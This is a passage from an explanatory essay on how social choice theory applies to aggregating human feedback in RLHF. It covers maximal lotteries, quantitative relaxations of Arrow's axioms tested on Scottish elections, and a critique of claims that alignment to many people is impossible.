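Lotteries give minorities limited protection. If one response beats every other by 51 percent to 49, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, Nash learning without a penalty for departing from the original model varies its responses only when no response beats all the others. In their random model with three annotators, the chance that one response beats all the others is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so four times as many responses roughly halve it. When responses do vary, two users can get different answers to the same question.

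Another possibility is to pick a person at random and follow their preferences, which gives everyone an equal chance of being the dictator. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a single model can have the same expected impact as this procedure when preferences are linear.

Another argument for lotteries is based on welfare. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that compares the highest possible average utility with the average a rule achieves in the worst case. The parameter η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. When η is large, Bradley–Terry training can fall short of the highest average by a factor of at least about η, while a maximal lottery limits the factor to about η/2. No rule can improve on the lottery's limit if each annotator makes only one comparison. The theorem puts everyone's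 utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, so it assumes we can compare utilities between people.

### Measuring partial violations

A rule violates one of Arrow's conditions if it fails for even one profile, so the theorem doesn't distinguish rare failures from constant ones. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pass-or-fail test with two scores from 0 to 1, computed for a particular profile.

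The first score measures independence by counting how many pairs of the remaining alternatives switch order when each alternative is removed in turn. The second measures agreement with majorities. For the pair on which the smallest share of voters agrees with the overall ranking, it is that share divided by the share who disagree. If the overall ranking never goes against a majority, the score is 1.

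In the first case with ten annotators, the Borda ranking is *abc*. Removing *c* reverses *a* and *b*. Removing *b* changes nothing, and removing *a* leaves a tie between *b* and *c*, which we can break in favor of *b*. One of three possible reversals occurs, so the first score is 2/3. Only four of the ten annotators agree that *a* is better than *b*, so the second score is 4/6, which is also 2/3. In the second case, both scores are 1.

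Sana and colleagues show that a rule is a dictatorship exactly when the first score is always 1 and the second is always above 0. This restates Arrow's theorem without weakening its assumptions. The first score involves removing an alternative, as in Arrow's example of the dead candidate, so it matches the theorem's independence condition only if we assume the rule treats smaller sets of alternatives consistently.

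They computed the two scores for five voting methods on 1,070 Scottish local elections, and the Borda count most often did best on both. In one ward in Renfrewshire, for example, it scored 0.93 and 1.00, while counting only first choices scored 0.80 and 0.44. Bradley–Terry training acts like a Borda count under ideal conditions, so its violations may often be mild too. But these results come from Scottish ballots rather than comparisons of chatbot responses, and a real reward model has additional problems from using features.

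### Whether alignment to many people is impossible

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule can train an AI system while treating all annotators equally. His list of Arrow's conditions leaves out unrestricted domain, so he does not ask whether annotators' preferences are varied enough for the theorem to apply. Even if they are, his conclusion doesn't follow, because the Borda count treats all annotators equally. The theorem shows only that a rule that treats them equally must violate one of Arrow's other conditions.

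Mishra's stronger claim, that "universal" alignment through RLHF is impossible, rests on Sen's theorem about private spheres. In his example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is complicated. Annotator A ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. Annotator B ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. Mishra argues that respecting individual rights requires "complicated" to beat "fascist" and "not fascist" to beat "complicated", and that this leads to an inconsistency. But choosing "not fascist" satisfies both requirements and goes against no unanimous preference, so the example doesn't illustrate Sen's theorem, although the theorem is still valid.

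In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues treat Arrow's theorem more constructively, as the start of a large literature on what becomes possible when we weaken his conditions. They want developers to use that literature when people's feedback conflicts. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) still draws a pessimistic conclusion, citing the theorem for the claim that no logically coherent definition of society's best interest can be fair, consistent and non-dictatorial.

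The pessimism has a good argument behind it. Restricting preferences to weighted sums of features does not avoid the theorem, and neither does making people's preferences a little more alike. Any developer who uses only rankings therefore has to give up something that looks reasonable, and the data cannot determine what. In the first case with ten annotators, standard training puts *a* first even though six people prefer *b* to it. Two companies with identical data can train different models by choosing different rules. Mishra recommends that developers publish their rule, which makes sense whether or not his theorem-based claims are right.

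But having to give up one of Arrow's conditions does not make alignment impossible. Developers can give up independence, as they already do, or use lotteries instead of an ordering. They can also collect more information than rankings provide. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison from each annotator is not enough to identify how preferences are distributed in the population, but two are enough under certain assumptions. Sana and colleagues reply to Mishra that he shows the limits of what a rule can achieve perfectly, while their scores help developers choose a rule that comes close. Developers can also train different models for different groups, as Mishra suggests, so that one ranking does not have to serve everyone.

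None of these options makes people agree. If a prompt has only two possible responses, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions, and 49 percent of users may still get the response they like less. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't explain this problem, which is serious for anyone who wants a chatbot to suit everybody.
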